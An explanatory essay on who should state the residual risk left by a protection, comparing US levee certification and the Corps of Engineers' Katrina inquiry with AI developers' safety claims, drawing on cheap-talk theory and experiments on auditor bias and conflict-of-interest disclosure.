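# Who should state residual risk: the builder of a protection or an independent party

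## Residual risk and the parties who can state it

A levee is an embankment or wall that keeps a river or the sea off low ground. It makes floods rarer but can't rule them out, because a big enough flood runs over the top and any levee can break. Engineers call this *residual risk*, meaning the chance and size of the harm that remain after a protection is in place and working as intended, including the chance that it fails. The safeguards that a company adds to its advanced AI model, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon, also leave some residual risk. Someone has to tell everyone else how large that risk is. The builder of a protection usually knows the most about it but may have the most to lose by answering frankly. An outsider may have less to lose but also much less information.

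Several American bodies have decades of practice at stating residual risk. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) designed and built many of the country's levees. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs federal flood insurance and draws the maps used to determine who must buy it. According to USACE and FEMA's *National Levee Safety Guidelines* (2024), the country has about 24,000 miles of levees, and more than 23 million people live and work behind them. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* reports that 31% of levees have not yet had any risk assessment.

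### Adding up the ways water gets in

In ordinary speech, and in a fair amount of technical writing, "risk" just means probability. Davis and Munger, in *Flood Risk and Concepts for a National Flood Risk Classification System*, a paper for a Corps workshop in 2014, treat this as an error. On their account "the risk of flooding is 1 in 100" is wrong, because 1 in 100 is only the likelihood, and risk also includes how bad the flood would be. To estimate residual risk they take a range of floods, from the smallest that would wet the area to ones that would swamp it, set the likelihood of each beside the harm it would do, and add up the results. For a levee the sum has four parts, one for each way that water can get in:

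R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + p₄c₄

Here p is the yearly probability of flooding by one route and c is the harm if it happens. Because floods come in a continuous range of sizes, the sum should strictly be an integral. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) defines expected annual damage as the integral of the damage–probability function.

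The Corps lists the four routes on its public page *Flood Risk General Information*:

- Breach before overtopping. The levee gives way while the water is still below its crest, perhaps because water has seeped underneath.
- Overtopping with breach. Water runs over the crest, erodes the levee and opens a gap.
- Malfunction of a component. A gate stays open, a pump stops or a culvert blocks.
- Overtopping without breach. Water spills over and the levee stands. Even a levee that performs perfectly leaves this risk.

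The next table gives invented numbers for a town behind a levee that an engineer has certified against the "100-year flood", the flood that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. The levee is somewhat higher than that flood, so water overtops it in only 0.5% of years. For simplicity, no two of the four events in the table happen in the same year.

| How the water gets in | Chance per year | Depth in the streets | Damage | Chance × damage |
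|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach before overtopping | 0.2% | 8 feet | $400 million | $800,000 |
| Overtopping with breach | 0.3% | 10 feet | $500 million | $1,500,000 |
| Failed gate | 1.0% | 1 foot | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Overtopping without breach | 0.2% | 2 feet | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Total | 1.7% | | | $2,600,000 |

The most common event, a failed gate, adds little to the total. The two kinds of breach have a combined chance of only 0.5% a year but account for $2.3 million of the $2.6 million. If the same levee protected a town in a deeper bowl, where a breach would do twice the damage, the residual risk would rise to $4.9 million a year. Both towns could truthfully advertise "100-year protection", but a house buyer couldn't learn from that phrase how deep the water would be or how likely the levee is to break.

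An average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. The invented town's losses average $2.6 million a year, but it loses nothing in most years and then, perhaps, $400 million in a night. Davis and Munger therefore also describe a curve, used in dam safety, that plots the yearly chance of losing more than a given number of lives, and they would estimate deaths separately from property losses.

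Analysts also have to choose which risks to add up. The Corps grades levees from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and Davis and Munger explain that this grade reflects *incremental* risk, the part that comes from the levee breaking or malfunctioning. It leaves out the fourth row of the table. That omission is trivial in the invented town, but for a low, sturdy levee that water often overtops, it could be most of the risk. So an honest good grade from the builder doesn't show that residual risk is low. Estimates also usually leave out the failure of other structures, such as a dam upstream, because including them is too complicated.

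### What "100-year" certifies

The federal government chose the 1% flood as the basis for its insurance programme in the 1960s. The US Geological Survey's *100-Year Flood* (2010), a handout by Robert Holmes and Karen Dinicola, says this was thought to be a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. The name "100-year flood" misleads people into expecting 100 years between floods. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of staying dry through a 30-year mortgage, and so a 26% chance of flooding at least once. FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a FEMA page for consumers, gives this as 1 in 4, which is probably the most useful form for a house buyer. By the same arithmetic, the invented town has a 40% chance of some flooding over 30 years and a 14% chance of a breach.

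A levee gets its 100-year status in two steps. First, the levee's owner or the municipality assembles drawings, surveys and soil analyses, and a registered engineer, or a federal agency that designs levees, *certifies* that the levee meets the standard. Then FEMA reviews the file and, if satisfied, *accredits* the levee, which removes most of the land behind it from the zone where federal law requires flood insurance. By the civil engineers' count, FEMA has accredited more than 1,100 levee systems.

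*Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas*, the federal rule that governs both the engineer's certification and FEMA's review, limits what either one establishes. A river levee must normally stand three feet above the 100-year flood, and its owner must show that erosion and seepage will not make it fail in such a flood. Certification is not a warranty, and FEMA's review determines only the zone on the map, not "how a structure or system will perform in a flood event." The engineer judges whether the levee passes for one size of flood, FEMA accepts that judgment for insurance purposes, and neither has to estimate the total in the table above.

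FEMA prints a note on its maps that an accredited levee can fail or be overtopped. Some proposals would have required the maps to identify residual risk behind levees, but none had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Levee Safety and Risk* (2017). The Corps has linked accreditation more closely to risk through its *Transition Guidance for Levee System Evaluations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2019), which requires staff who advise FEMA on accreditation to base new evaluations on a risk assessment.

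### Why it matters who speaks

People build, buy and lend based on what they hear about a levee, so a reassuring statement can become less true once people act on it. FEMA warns local officials that a false sense of safety can draw investment onto land behind levees and so raise the risk. The Corps' *Sponsor's Guide to the USACE Levee Safety Program* (2018) names new development as a primary risk factor in a growing number of systems. If accreditation brought enough building to the invented town to double every figure in the damage column, its residual risk would rise from $2.6 million to $5.2 million a year with no change to the levee.

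AI models raise the same problem, but with fewer outward signs than a levee, which anyone can walk along. The customers, investors, insurers and officials who depend on a developer's safety claims mostly cannot inspect the evidence behind them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. A business that puts a model in charge of something important is therefore relying on someone else's account of its safety.

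### Five jobs

Stating residual risk involves gathering the evidence, estimating the risk, wording the result, publishing it and keeping it up to date. For an American levee, these jobs fall to at least five parties: the Corps, FEMA, the certifying engineer, the city and the *local sponsor*, which runs and maintains the levee. More than half of the 2,000-odd sponsors in the Corps' programme are levee districts, drainage districts or other water authorities. Only about 15% are city or county governments, so the body that maintains the levee is usually not the one that issues building permits for the land behind it.

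In AI, the parties that could state residual risk are the developer, an *evaluator* that tests models or judges their risk, an *auditor* that checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, a government safety institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, and an insurer. The right-hand column of the table describes what each could do, which is much more than most of them do now.

| Job | US levee: who does it | AI model: who could do it |
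|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Corps inspects levees in its programme; sponsor supplies maintenance history; certifying engineer analyses the structure; owner or city pays for the certification file | Developer supplies logs, test results and incident records; evaluator or institute tests the model; auditor examines records and interviews staff |
| Estimating | Corps estimates the chance of a breach and the harm; certifying engineer judges pass or fail against the 100-year flood; FEMA sets the flood zone | Developer, evaluator or institute estimates the risk; insurer puts a price on it |
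| Wording | Corps and sponsor prepare a plain summary; FEMA words the notes on its map; sponsor and city explain the risk locally | Developer writes a risk report; evaluator and auditor write their own findings |
| Publishing | Corps posts the summary in a public database; FEMA issues the map; sponsor and city hold meetings | Developer, evaluator, auditor or institute, depending on who holds the right to publish |
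| Updating | Corps reassesses, typically every five to ten years; city reports physical changes to FEMA within six months; FEMA revises the map | Developer at each release; evaluator continuously or at intervals; auditor yearly; insurer at renewal |

Evidence often decides whether a levee is certified. *Levee Certification & Accreditation Informational Webinar* (2026), a set of training slides for Pennsylvania communities, attributes most failed certifications to paperwork that was lost or never produced, rather than to bad earthworks. According to the slides, the levee's owner or the municipality hires and pays the certifying engineer. The slides list cheaper insurance and easier development among the reasons to seek certification.

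The National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) describes how the Army Corps of Engineers inspected Dallas's levees in 2009 and rated them unacceptable, after which FEMA began to remap the land behind them as a high-hazard area. The city spent more than $25 million on engineering studies and planning repairs. Partly using that new evidence, the Corps ran a fuller risk analysis and concluded that major floods were rarer and far shorter than it had believed, and that past slides on the levee slopes did not pose an unacceptable risk. The second assessment was probably better because it used much more data. But it also cut the city's repair bill, and the city had paid for some of the data, so a resident who knew only the two assessments could not have told whether better evidence or lobbying had changed the result.

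Even when a risk estimate is sound, parties can influence how it is worded and published. Under the *Sponsor's Guide*, the Corps estimates the risk, but the sponsor decides how to approach the community about it. The public database carries summaries, and the Corps withholds the rest for security reasons, though sponsors can see the detailed assessments. The National Research Council found that federal agencies were sending the public uncoordinated messages about flood risk and defined risk, and even levees, differently. A body that commissions a review can sometimes stop it. In March 2025 the Corps told the National Academies to stop work on their *Review of the National Levee Safety Guidelines*, and no report came out.

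With AI models, the developer still does most of the five jobs or controls who does them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, under which the company's own research or product teams review the residual risk assessment and a leadership team decides whether to release the model. Brundage and colleagues say that developers that give outsiders access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators who work inside the company to take over the wording and publishing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and publish at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive details but not findings it disliked.

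Law has begun to give some of these jobs to independent parties. Charnock and colleagues cite two examples. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law. As with an engineer's certificate for a levee, a developer can pass the audit without anyone having estimated how much risk remains.

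### Two limits of the comparison

Flood engineers can estimate probabilities partly by counting past floods. The US Geological Survey runs more than 7,500 streamgages, some with records going back about a century, but the estimates are still uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the Survey is 90% confident that the 100-year flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, a range equal to most of a levee's three-foot margin. On the Cedar River in Iowa, an estimate from the first 20 years of data differs widely from one that uses all 106 years. AI catastrophes have no such record. An evaluator can count how often a safeguard fails under attack in a test, which resembles measuring how a levee performs under load. But the evaluator has to use judgment to estimate how often a capable and determined attacker will appear and how much harm would follow. A statement of residual risk for an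 AI model therefore has to depend much more on argument, and on the reader's trust in whoever is making it.

AI models also change much faster than levees. Davis and Munger stress that every risk estimate describes one moment, and it should list the conditions it depends on. For a levee, those conditions change slowly, as banks erode, gates rust and houses go up. The Corps once drafted a rule, *Certification of Levee Systems for the National Flood Insurance Program*, that would have let its certifications stand for up to ten years. Brundage and colleagues expect parts of an AI audit to become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users find new uses for it. They propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. But someone has to notice when that happens, and the developer will be the first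 to know unless an outsider has continuous access.

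## How a speaker's interests change what it says about risk

In the early 1980s economists worked out the main theory of how an informed party's interests shape what it tells others, mostly with sellers and buyers in mind. Psychologists later ran experiments on auditors and students. Self-interest pushes a speaker to reveal everything under some conditions, but under others even someone sincerely trying to be fair errs in the client's favor.

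### When one kind of mistake costs more

An engineer believes that the expected damage behind a levee is between $1 million and $6 million a year, with every figure in that range equally likely. The engineer has to publish a single number, and the midpoint is $3.5 million. If the published number is too high, land values fall needlessly and the client is angry, but if it is too low, probably nobody will find out for decades. Suppose that each dollar of overstatement harms the engineer four times as much as each dollar of understatement.

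Call the true risk x and the reported risk r. The engineer's loss is

L(r, x) = 4(r − x) if r is above x

L(r, x) = x − r if r is below x

Let F(r) be the probability, on the engineer's own honest estimate, that the truth lies below r. Raising the report by a tiny amount d costs the engineer 4d if the truth lies below r, and saves d if it lies above. The expected loss is smallest where the two effects balance:

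4F(r) = 1 − F(r), so F(r) = 1/5

The engineer's best report is therefore the 20th percentile of the honest estimate, which here is $2 million. If overstating is k times as bad for the engineer as understating by the same amount, the best report is the percentile 1/(1 + k).

The engineer hasn't said anything the evidence rules out. The less the engineer knows, the further the report falls below the middle. If new surveys narrowed the range to between $3 million and $4 million, the same penalties would produce a report of $3.2 million, much closer to the middle.

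This matters more for AI, where honest estimates can differ by multiples. Suppose a levee engineer's uncertainty and an AI developer's both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two for the engineer and a factor of ten for the developer. Under the same four-to-one penalty, the engineer reports about 56% of the middle estimate and the developer about 14%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same pressure distorts a statement more when the evidence behind it is thin.

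A reader who knew the penalties could correct for them by treating every published figure as a 20th percentile. But a speaker who expected that correction would have a reason to publish an even lower figure.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when both sides anticipate each other in this way. It deals with what is now called *cheap talk*, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. Such talk is common. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without the costly signals that economists often study.

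In the simplest case, risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The speaker knows the true value, x. The listener hears the speaker's message and acts on a best guess, a. The listener's loss is (a − x)², so the listener wants the guess to match the truth. The speaker's loss is (a − (x − b))², so the speaker wants the guess to be lower than the truth by b. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets up the same problem with a speaker who wants the guess to be higher than the truth.

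Suppose the bias b is 1/20. Even with a bias this small, exact figures can't stay informative. If the listener believed them, a speaker who saw 0.60 would say 0.55. The listener would learn to add 0.05, the speaker would learn to subtract 0.10, and so on until the figures carried no information. Broad categories can stay informative, because reporting the next category down would lower the listener's estimate more than the speaker wants.

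To find the boundaries between categories, note that a listener who hears a category guesses its midpoint. At a boundary tᵢ the speaker must be indifferent between the categories on either side, so the action the speaker wants, tᵢ − b, must lie halfway between their midpoints:

tᵢ − b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each category is narrower than the one below it by 4b, or one fifth of the scale. With three categories, the widths w, w − 1/5 and w − 2/5 must add up to 1, so w = 8/15. With four, the narrowest would need a width of −1/20, so there can be at most three.

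| Message | True risk lies between | Width | Listener acts as if risk were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 8/15 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 8/15 and 13/15 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| High | 13/15 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

A speaker who sees a risk of 0.60 would like the listener to act on 0.55. The listener would act on 0.70 after hearing "medium" and on 0.27 after hearing "low". Since 0.70 is closer to 0.55, the speaker does best by saying "medium", which is true. But "low" covers more than half the scale, so the listener learns rather little when a party known to favor reassurance calls a risk low, though "high" from the same party is quite precise.

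With a bias of 1/100, seven categories remain. At 1/4, the second category shrinks to nothing and the speaker can't convey any information. According to the MIT notes, the speaker also can't convey any when the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

The speaker suffers from this too. In the three-category case, its average loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to telling the exact truth. So a builder that wants readers to believe its good news may have a selfish reason to submit to checks it can't control.

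Three categories is also the best case. Under Sobel and Crawford's theorem, as given in lecture slides from Columbia University, coarser arrangements are possible, down to a single category that conveys no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. In the model, the speaker also knows the risk perfectly and the listener knows the speaker's bias perfectly. Neither condition is realistic for a levee or an AI model.

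### When readers can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says that most theory of this kind follows either the cheap-talk approach or one in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The second approach gives a far more hopeful answer.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose quality. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this reasoning and so states the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*. By the same logic, if a builder refused to publish a levee's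 risk, everyone would assume the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product hides nothing that matters from buyers who understand his motives. He could always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave buyers with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But buyers who understand his motives can't be too optimistic on average. Since no report leaves them too pessimistic, none can leave them too optimistic either.

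The argument needs several conditions, and most of them are shaky for residual risk.

| Condition | Levees | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can check claims cheaply | Anyone can measure a levee's height; few can check for seepage underneath | Fails for most readers, because the evidence is confidential and takes expertise |
| Readers know that the speaker knows | Fails for the 31% of levees that have had no risk assessment | Fails when outsiders can't tell which tests the developer has run |
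| Readers can tell when the speaker is holding something back | Fails for the public, though sponsors can see the Corps' detailed assessments | Fails unless an outsider can inspect the records |
| Readers can take in the whole report | Fails for most residents, who rely on a summary | Fails for most customers; specialist staff at a regulator might manage |
| Readers treat silence as bad news | Doubtful: residents may take the end of an insurance requirement as reassurance | Plausible for an insurer or large customer, who can walk away; doubtful for the public |

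Milgrom states that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also shows that if a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, k, the salesman reports the k most favourable. A short public summary written by an interested party could be selective in the same way, even if every line were accurate. Requiring a developer to list every test it has run, even without the results, would help because readers could then ask about tests missing from the summary.

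A speaker's ignorance of a risk is harder to deal with than its secrecy. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies a version of the cheap-talk problem in which the speaker has to pay for its information. He finds that the speaker passes on everything it learns, since it has little reason to buy details it would later hide. In that setting, self-interest affects which questions the speaker investigates. For example, a levee owner might never commission a seepage study, and so would have no results to conceal.

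Grossman suggests that when a product's quality is too hard to describe or verify, the seller can guarantee it against breakdown, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than a full guarantee. This works for cars. An engineer who certifies a levee gives no such guarantee, but residents can't infer much from that, because even a firm with good levees couldn't pay for the destruction of a town. An AI developer would likewise be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

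### Bias without lying

Research on financial auditors, who check companies' published accounts, suggests that interests often affect what speakers believe, not only how much of the truth they choose to tell. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most professionals don't notice how their interests affect their conclusions, a process they call "moral seduction". In their account, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, and the next year accepts something slightly worse because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the problem together. They quote an accountants' representative who may well have been sincere when he told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being."

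*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Nobody's real income or client was at stake, so even a modest gap is notable. But the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly between the groups. The participants may also have been unusually careful, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron.

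A second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent for each. All of them read the same information. After reporting to the buyer or seller they represented, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had some effect but badly underestimated it. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was about $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

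Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and how agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, getting to know the principal personally made no significant difference either. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias them. If that holds outside the laboratory, paying an evaluator a fixed fee wouldn't remove the bias as long as the evaluator still felt it was working for the developer.

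Moore and colleagues (2006) cite evidence that people go along with a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. If so, someone reviewing a developer's own risk report should write down an independent estimate before reading the developer's. In the 2010 experiment, however, asking auditors for their own valuation first made no significant difference. The precaution may still be sensible, since it takes little effort.

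The accounting scholar Mark Nelson doubted that such evidence justified reform and argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. They conceded that researchers had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. Better evidence on who should choose and pay the checker comes from a later field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and from the history of credit ratings.

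### Warning readers about the conflict

The usual remedy is to let an interested party speak but make it declare its interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this disclosure can leave the listener worse off.

Their experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed its value. The experimenters paid all estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for getting estimators to guess accurately and others for getting them to guess high, and they told only some estimators about the second arrangement.

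| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

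When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may expect listeners to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who hadn't been told, but the advice had gone up by $4. Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

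Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. The average guess after a warning was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of houses near the campus, which participants could judge better. It kept the same pairs together for four rounds and had advisers write out the disclosure by hand. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure still had a similar effect on payoffs.

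People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

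Later experiments have qualified the result. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several in which disclosure reduced bias. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, disclosure helped when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In others, it helped when listeners could punish bad advice or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these set-ups made lying unrealistically obvious, because the advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and some gave answers outside it. Cain ran the original experiments and so has a stake in the argument. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and gave advisers a reputation to protect, and they too conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that it may be unnecessary where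 advisers compete for clients.

Statements of residual risk resemble Cain's experiments more than those of his critics, because the plausible range is wide, feedback may take decades, and a bad estimate rarely proves bad faith. Disclosing that the developer paid for a review is still worthwhile, if only because a regulator or journalist can follow it up, but it is a poor substitute for removing the conflict. Professional readers may do better than students who saw a jar for ten seconds, though these experiments didn't test that.

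### Admissions and alarms

A speaker's interests can also make a statement more believable. Suppose one levee in five is weak, and a builder calls 95% of sound levees and 60% of weak ones safe. A resident who hears "safe" should lower the chance that the levee is weak from 20% to about 14%, while one who hears "weak" should raise it to 67%. The admission should change the resident's estimate more because this builder seldom calls a sound levee weak.

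Evidence that audiences respond in this way is thin. Cain cites 2005 work by Mercer suggesting that company managers who give bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least in the short term. He also warns that a patient whose doctor admits to taking a drug company's money may decide that the doctor is unusually open and trust the prescription more. Similarly, a risk report that dwells on small flaws could make readers more willing to believe its main conclusion.

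Admitting a risk goes against a speaker's interest only if the speaker has nothing to gain from it, and many speakers gain from causing alarm. Cain mentions the car mechanic who recommends costly repairs, and Moore and colleagues mention the doctor who prescribes treatments and then performs them. A levee's owner may need a frightening assessment to get money for repairs. An official who expects to be blamed for a flood that comes without warning, but not for a needless warning, will lean towards warning. Insurers sell more cover to worried people, and an auditor who finds problems may get more work the next year as a result.

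The penalties are then reversed. If understating is penalized four times as heavily as overstating, the best report is the 80th percentile. Given the AI developer's uncertainty in the earlier example, a speaker who fears overstating and one who fears understating would publish figures that differ by a factor of almost 50, even though both use the same evidence and neither lies. For the levee engineer, the factor would be about three.

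The cheap-talk categories also reverse when the speaker wants the listener to act as if risk were 1/20 higher than it is. "Low" then covers only the bottom 2/15 of the scale, and "high" covers everything above 7/15. So a reader has to know which way a speaker is biased before deciding whether its reassurance or its alarm deserves more weight. The direction of the bias can also change. A builder that played down a risk while seeking approval for a project may play it up once it needs money for repairs.

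## The levee builder: the US Army Corps of Engineers

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised a system of hurricane defences around the city and made the Corps mainly responsible for designing and building it. When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, the Corps had about 125 miles of levees and floodwalls in place but still hadn't finished the system. The storm broke through the defences and flooded about 80% of the city. The Corps then had to explain why its levees had failed and how much danger remained, and it was much franker about the remaining danger than about the failures.

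### What the Corps stood to gain and lose

Private firms built the defences and local authorities maintained them, according to the National Academies' *Structural Performance of the New Orleans Hurricane Protection System During Hurricane Katrina* (2006). But the Corps was responsible for the design, so an honest account of the failure had to include its own engineers' mistakes. Others shared some of the blame. *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, quotes testimony from Raymond Seed, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the Corps had wanted to put floodgates on three drainage canals that run into the city. The local agency that pumps out the city's water feared that gates would interfere with its work, and the Corps reluctantly lined the canals with floodwalls instead.

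The Corps also depends on Congress for its projects. When one fails, Congress may question giving the Corps another, so the Corps has a reason to defend its old work. But the remaining danger is also the best argument for new work. In June 2007, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Orleans is still at risk*, the Corps was partway through a $7 billion levee programme in the city. That December it was due to offer Congress further options costing tens of billions.

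The Corps had much less to fear from the courts. The Flood Control Act of 1928, which Congress passed after the great Mississippi flood of 1927, exempts the United States from liability for damage from floods or flood waters. This immunity makes it easier for an agency to admit that a levee is weak, because it is unlikely to have to pay for the damage if the levee fails. It also removes a penalty for keeping quiet. The Corps could still lose its reputation and perhaps some of its future budget.

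### An inquiry into its own levees

In October 2005 Lieutenant General Carl Strock, who commanded the Corps, set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET) to investigate the failure, with Ed Link of the University of Maryland as director. More than 150 experts from eight government agencies, 25 universities and 23 private firms eventually took part. They had to explain the failure and also estimate the risk that the city still faced.

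An external review panel from the American Society of Civil Engineers and a committee formed by the National Academies reviewed the work at the Army's invitation. The panel could advise IPET but could not approve or reject its findings.

In its first letter, in February 2006, the National Academies committee praised IPET's energy but criticised its nine-month schedule, which it thought could force hasty decisions and left little time for review. It asked IPET to state how confident it was in its data and to pay more attention to weak ground away from the breaches. The second request was the most important for estimating residual risk, because people would be relying on the walls that had survived Katrina when the next storm came.

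IPET explained the most damaging failures in detail. On the 17th Street Canal, the water broke through without reaching the top of the wall. According to *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, IPET found that the rising water pushed the concrete wall away from the canal and opened a gap between the wall and the levee. Water poured into the gap and pressed on the buried steel sheets that supported the wall. A weak layer of clay under the levee then gave way, and the bank slid sideways.

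Engineers often express a safety margin as the ratio of a structure's strength to the load it must bear. The Corps had designed these walls for a ratio of 1.3. The civil engineers' panel calculated in 2007 that a water-filled gap lowers the ratio by about 30%, which would bring it to about 0.9. So a wall with a gap behind it would have been on the point of failing at its design load even if the designers had judged the soil correctly. The panel found that they had overestimated the soil's strength.

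Strock himself admitted part of this in April 2006, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the Corps had not allowed for this kind of failure and that one could call it a design failure. He also said that the Corps had not known before Katrina that a wall could fail in this way. The admission went against his interest because it damaged the reputation of the agency he led. The claim of ignorance limited that damage, and it was the part that outsiders disputed.

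### What the designers could have known

A separate team, led from Berkeley with money from the National Science Foundation, investigated the same failures. Two of its leaders, Seed and Robert Bea, objected to IPET's suggestion that nobody had foreseen the problem. They argued that the Corps had understood the region's difficult geology well since the 1950s and so should not have called the weak soil at the 17th Street Canal unexpected. They also pointed to a 1985 test near Morgan City, Louisiana, for which the Corps built a levee and floodwall to imitate the conditions it expected on the New Orleans canals. In their view, the test predicted exactly the failure that happened twenty years later.

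IPET's draft report of June 2006, about 6,000 pages long, stated that there was "no evidence of government or contractor negligence or malfeasance." In October the National Academies committee objected that these were legal terms and that IPET's technical study hadn't addressed the question. The committee also disputed the claim that the gap was an unknown problem, since the Corps had researched it as early as 1988. Facing South's *Corps out of control?*, which is openly hostile to the Corps, reports that Link accepted the criticism and that the Corps had already begun rewriting parts of the draft.

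Seed and Bea seem to have the stronger argument, at least about the Corps as an institution. The engineers who designed a particular wall may never have seen the 1985 test or understood what it meant, but residents were relying on the agency, and the agency had the result. *Organized for Success* (2006), a chapter of the final report by the Berkeley-led Independent Levee Investigation Team, argues that human and organisational errors far outweighed mechanical causes.

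The Corps was also sincerely wrong about a simpler matter, the height of its own structures. Land in the New Orleans area sinks by up to an inch every three years, and until October 2005 surveyors and engineers measured the levees against reference heights that nobody had checked for several years. Structures on one major canal, which the Corps had built to 15 feet above sea level, stood at just over 12 feet when Katrina arrived. That loss nearly equals the three-foot margin that FEMA normally requires of an accredited river levee. Even an honest statement of residual risk from the Corps in 2004 would probably have been too reassuring.

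### The paid reviewers

In October 2007 Seed filed a 42-page ethics complaint with the American Society of Civil Engineers about its reviewers. According to ENR's *Internal Review Clears Society of Ethics Violations*, he said they had improperly accepted positions in an investigation the Corps was sponsoring and had failed to point out mistakes in the rebuilding of the levees. He and Levees.org, a New Orleans campaign group, later also criticised the Society for taking $1.1 million from the Corps to fund the review.

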